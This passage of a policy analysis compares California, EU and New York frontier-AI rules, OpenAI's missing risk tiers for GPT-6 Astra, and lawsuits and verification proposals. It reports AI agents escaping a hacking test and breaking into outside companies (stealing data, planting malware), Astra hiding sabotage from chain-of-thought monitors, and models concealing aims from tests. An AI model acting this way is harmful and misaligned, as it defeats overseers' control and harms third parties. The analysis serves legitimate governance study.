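| What must it do after a material change? | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | Send the AI Office the new text, with a changelog explaining how and why it changed | Much the same as in California |
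| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who enforces it? | Attorney general | European Commission | Attorney general |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Duties in force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Not yet in force |

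Penalties are much larger in Europe than in California or New York. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a European fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself and, in serious cases, restrict the model's sale. In California and New York, the penalty for breaking a framework might cost a leading developer less than delaying a release by a day.

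### Three models without a risk tier

In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the Californian and European rules. In September, the Midas Project accused the company of violating SB 53 with its next three major releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had committed in the framework to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of the EU's four categories. None of the three system cards included a tier.

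The Midas Project was most concerned about the missing assessment of loss of control, because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks, but it did not explain the missing tiers.

The framework's wording is looser than the accusation suggests. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It promised to publish "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting", but did not expressly promise to publish the tiers. It also had much more to say about some categories than others:

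| Category | What the framework contains | What OpenAI published about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three tiers | A "Critical" rating under the older Preparedness Framework, with a definition very close to Tier 3 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three tiers | Evaluations under the Preparedness Framework, but no tier |
| Harmful manipulation | No table of tiers; the approach "remains exploratory" | No corresponding section and no tier |
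| Loss of control | Three tiers, "exploratory" except for AI that improves itself | Tests of alignment, but no tier |

The missing tier for hacking therefore mattered little, because readers could work it out from the Critical rating, but the missing tier for loss of control mattered more. A model reaches Tier 2 in that category if it matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks and can "reliably evade detection", including by monitors that read its chain of thought. OpenAI had reported that Astra could sometimes hide sabotage from such monitors when told to. A tier would have shown whether OpenAI considered this close to reliable evasion.

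Whether OpenAI broke the law depends partly on what it did before each release. If it chose a tier for loss of control but kept it private, it probably broke the duty to summarise its assessments. If it never assessed the risk, that would seem to contradict its statement in the framework that "currently, we estimate the severity and probability of harm" from loss of control.

OpenAI could also argue that it did the assessment under another name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on alignment, including "honeypot" tests that tempt the model to misbehave. Its changelog lists limits of this work, including that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable. A court might accept this section as the required summary, because the framework makes using tiers optional.

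OpenAI promised in the framework to record why it considers each model's risks acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that might stop being true. The attorney general could ask for the record for Astra, which should show whether anyone assessed loss of control, and when.

If the Midas Project is right, three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. The accusation about harmful manipulation is the weakest under California law, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include manipulation and OpenAI's framework has no tiers for it.

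### Which of two frameworks does the law enforce?

The Midas Project had already accused OpenAI in February of violating SB 53, in the dispute over safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) treated OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as the text the law made binding.

Three months later, OpenAI designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53. It said the new document applies "relevant parts" of the older Preparedness Framework to specific regulatory obligations. OpenAI wrote that it would keep using the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. If the company now released a model without safeguards that only the Preparedness Framework required, it could argue that it had broken a voluntary policy rather than the law.

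The governance framework lacks the Preparedness Framework's most important promise, which is to halt development of Critical models. In the governance framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and writes that a model within acceptable levels "may be approved for continued development". The framework doesn't define an acceptable level or list the safeguards that each tier requires. If California had wanted to enforce a halt on Astra in August, the designated framework would have given it little basis for doing so.

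However, a court could treat an appendix of OpenAI's older framework as part of the binding text. The newer framework refers readers to that appendix for details of how OpenAI decides on releases, and OpenAI wrote that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements also covers more than the designated framework. Suppose OpenAI wrote in a system card that it had applied every safeguard the Preparedness Framework required for a Critical model, when it knew it had not. That could be a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, whichever framework contained the rule. But if OpenAI skipped the safeguards and said nothing, the ban might not apply.

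A developer with two frameworks could publish a table that matches each commitment in one with its counterpart in the other and marks the ones it considers legally binding. For Astra, the table could have shown that Critical meant Tier 3 for hacking and that the older framework had no overall rating for loss of control. Anthropic could publish one for its Responsible Scaling Policy and its separate compliance framework.

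### California sues under older laws

The state's known action against OpenAI since September concerns the Hugging Face breach. The California Attorney General's office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with Californian laws. It had told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny investigations, so outsiders don't know whether it is examining the missing tiers.

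California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. Unfair competition law covers practices that other statutes make unlawful, so the state could still bring SB 53 into the case. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of failing "to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control.

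One reason to use the older laws may be that they offer more remedies. SB 53 sets only a financial penalty for a developer that breaks its framework. In the new case, Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. Each penalty is smaller, however. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported a figure of $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. The state would have to prove 200 violations by both defendants to reach the $1 million that a single breach of SB 53 can cost. It might do so if the court counted each misled customer as a separate violation.

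SB 53 may also not cover the breach. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death, bodily injury, or a catastrophe as the law defines it. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without injuring anyone, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents escaped during a hacking test, so the company could argue that the incident is excluded. The state could answer that the test was meant to measure hacking, not to provoke an escape. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI itself said in August that California's rules should go beyond reporting.

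The investigation has already given outsiders a figure they lacked. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both counts use the same definition, which they may not, the public knew about roughly a third of them. OpenAI may also have considered many of the incidents trivial.

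Even with legal powers, the attorney general has not obtained all of OpenAI's records. The complaint accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major developer had identified. No court has ruled on the dispute yet.

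### Do developers promise less when the law binds them?

A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. Its lawyers could reasonably change "we will test every model" to "we test models where appropriate". Under SB 53, they can do this before the company publishes its framework, and no regulator has to approve the result.

OpenAI's governance framework fits this prediction. It contains no rule for halting development, and the company's legal department oversees its revision. Anthropic also wrote a separate framework to comply with the law, with fewer firm commitments than its older policy. Two of the leading developers have thus written a less demanding document for regulators, which is the best available evidence that this incentive exists.

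But the law has made OpenAI address subjects it might otherwise have left out. The governance framework covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework did not treat as full categories. OpenAI also promised to review the document at least every 12 months and, for the EU, to write a remediation plan if it finds it has not followed the Code. Much of this comes from the EU's more specific requirements, which suggests that a law can limit vagueness by telling developers what they must cover.

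The law is harder to blame for weaker voluntary promises. Developers were already loosening their frameworks before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect, but that promise was in its voluntary policy, and the company gave reasons other than the law for dropping it. Keeping a separate legal document may even have protected the older policies, because a company can make an ambitious promise in its voluntary policy without risking a fine under the law.

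Privacy law offers a longer record. Since 2004, California has required commercial websites that collect personal information to post a privacy policy and follow it. Ryan Amos and colleagues (2021) studied more than a million versions of such policies from around the world, covering about two decades. Over that time, the policies doubled in length and became harder to read, and they seldom disclosed common ways of tracking visitors. Years of such rules therefore don't guarantee clear policies. California's rule may not have caused the change, though, because websites had other reasons to lengthen their policies, including new laws and new uses of data.

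Privacy cases also show that precise promises are easier to enforce. Snapchat told users that their messages would disappear for ever, but recipients could easily save them. The US Federal Trade Commission accused the company of deceiving users, and in 2014 Snapchat agreed to 20 years of independent monitoring of its privacy programme. Anyone could test whether a message had disappeared, but it would have been much harder for the commission to show that Snapchat had broken a promise to manage messages "appropriately".

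Vague wording can even let a company defend both its conduct and its policy. In February, OpenAI called the wording of its Preparedness Framework "ambiguous" but said it was confident that it had complied with the law. A court can interpret an ambiguous rule, but a company is more likely to avoid a penalty if its own reading is plausible. California could reduce this advantage by interpreting unclear wording against the developer that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts.

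### A weak promise that someone can enforce

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, has described SB 53 as setting a very low floor: a company adopts whatever safety plan it likes, changes it as needed, and must not violate it or lie about it. Even so, SB 53 can be worth having because it requires the developers it covers to have a framework. Without the law, a developer can abandon its framework or never publish one, as several signatories of the Seoul commitments showed.

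A weak promise that can be enforced may protect people better than a strong one that can't, depending on how much each covers and how likely the developer is to keep it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a voluntary promise covers 80% of the situations in which a model could cause a catastrophe, but the company would keep it only 30% of the time when doing so was expensive. The promise would then protect people in 24% of those situations (0.8 × 0.3). A legal promise that covered only 30% of them, but that the company kept 90% of the time, would protect people in 27%. If lawyers narrowed the legal promise to cover 20%, that figure would fall to 18%, and the voluntary promise would protect people better.

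The 90% in this example may be too high, since a $1 million penalty is small compared with the value of a major release. The threat of an investigation may deter a company more than the fine would. Investigators can question staff and obtain internal messages, and a finding that a company misled the public could worry its customers and investors.

The comparison also assumes that a developer must choose between the two promises. If it makes both, the legal one adds protection wherever the company would have broken the voluntary one. Lawmakers can therefore leave some ambitious promises voluntary, but they need to stop the legal text from becoming so weak that following it achieves little. Gallagher argues that this is the main weakness of the present system, because developers write the standards that others judge them by.

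### Licensed verifiers and the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would have outsiders judge whether those standards are good enough. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) explains that the bill would create licensed Independent Verification Organizations, whose technical experts would evaluate whether a company's framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Unlike SB 53, the bill would therefore let these organizations fault a framework even if the company had followed it perfectly.

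Freedman and Hadfield compare the idea to financial audits and the independent approval of aircraft and drugs. They expect verification to become its own field, so that less of the expertise is held by the companies that build the models. Insurers could then use the verifiers' findings to price AI risks, which would give careful developers a financial advantage. Freedman runs Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, so he is not a neutral observer.

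The bill was still a proposal when they wrote in August. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reported in mid-November that Congress had not passed comprehensive AI regulation, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported a pending bill.

Critics of compulsory audits doubt that anyone can yet carry them out. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, pointed out that a federal plan proposed by OpenAI relied on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that do not yet exist and would take years to develop. The same objection applies to the FRONTIER Act. If the government licensed verifiers before they had reliable methods, the verifiers' approval could make a framework look safer than it was.

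Seth and Sankarapu (2026) go further in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, arguing that no amount of ordinary testing can establish that a model has no hidden aims, because a model that conceals its aims during a test behaves the same as one that has none. In their survey of 21 laws, policies and voluntary frameworks, they rate SB 53 among those whose claims outsiders are least able to verify. They also criticise California for dropping the outside safety assessments in SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 53 does not require outside assessments, but it does include civil penalties, which they wrongly say were dropped.

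Seth and Sankarapu propose giving verifiers access to the inside of a model. Verifiers could then use a "linear probe", for example, which is a simple classifier that detects signs of deception in the model's internal activity while it writes an answer. In one experiment they cite, such probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods are not yet mature enough to settle the question alone. Verifiers would also need access to the model's weights or internal activity, which developers rarely give.

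Licensing verifiers also doesn't determine who chooses them, so developers might pick lenient ones, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did with their auditors. But a regulator could withdraw the licences of verifiers that missed serious problems.

Verifiers could start by checking simpler facts while the science improves. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. A contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet, and nobody had noticed the attacks at the time. In one case the models stole data, and in another they planted malware. Freedman and Hadfield use these incidents to show how much the public depends on companies choosing to disclose their failures. A verifier allowed to check whether the test environment could reach the internet could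 have found this failure without a theory of hidden aims.
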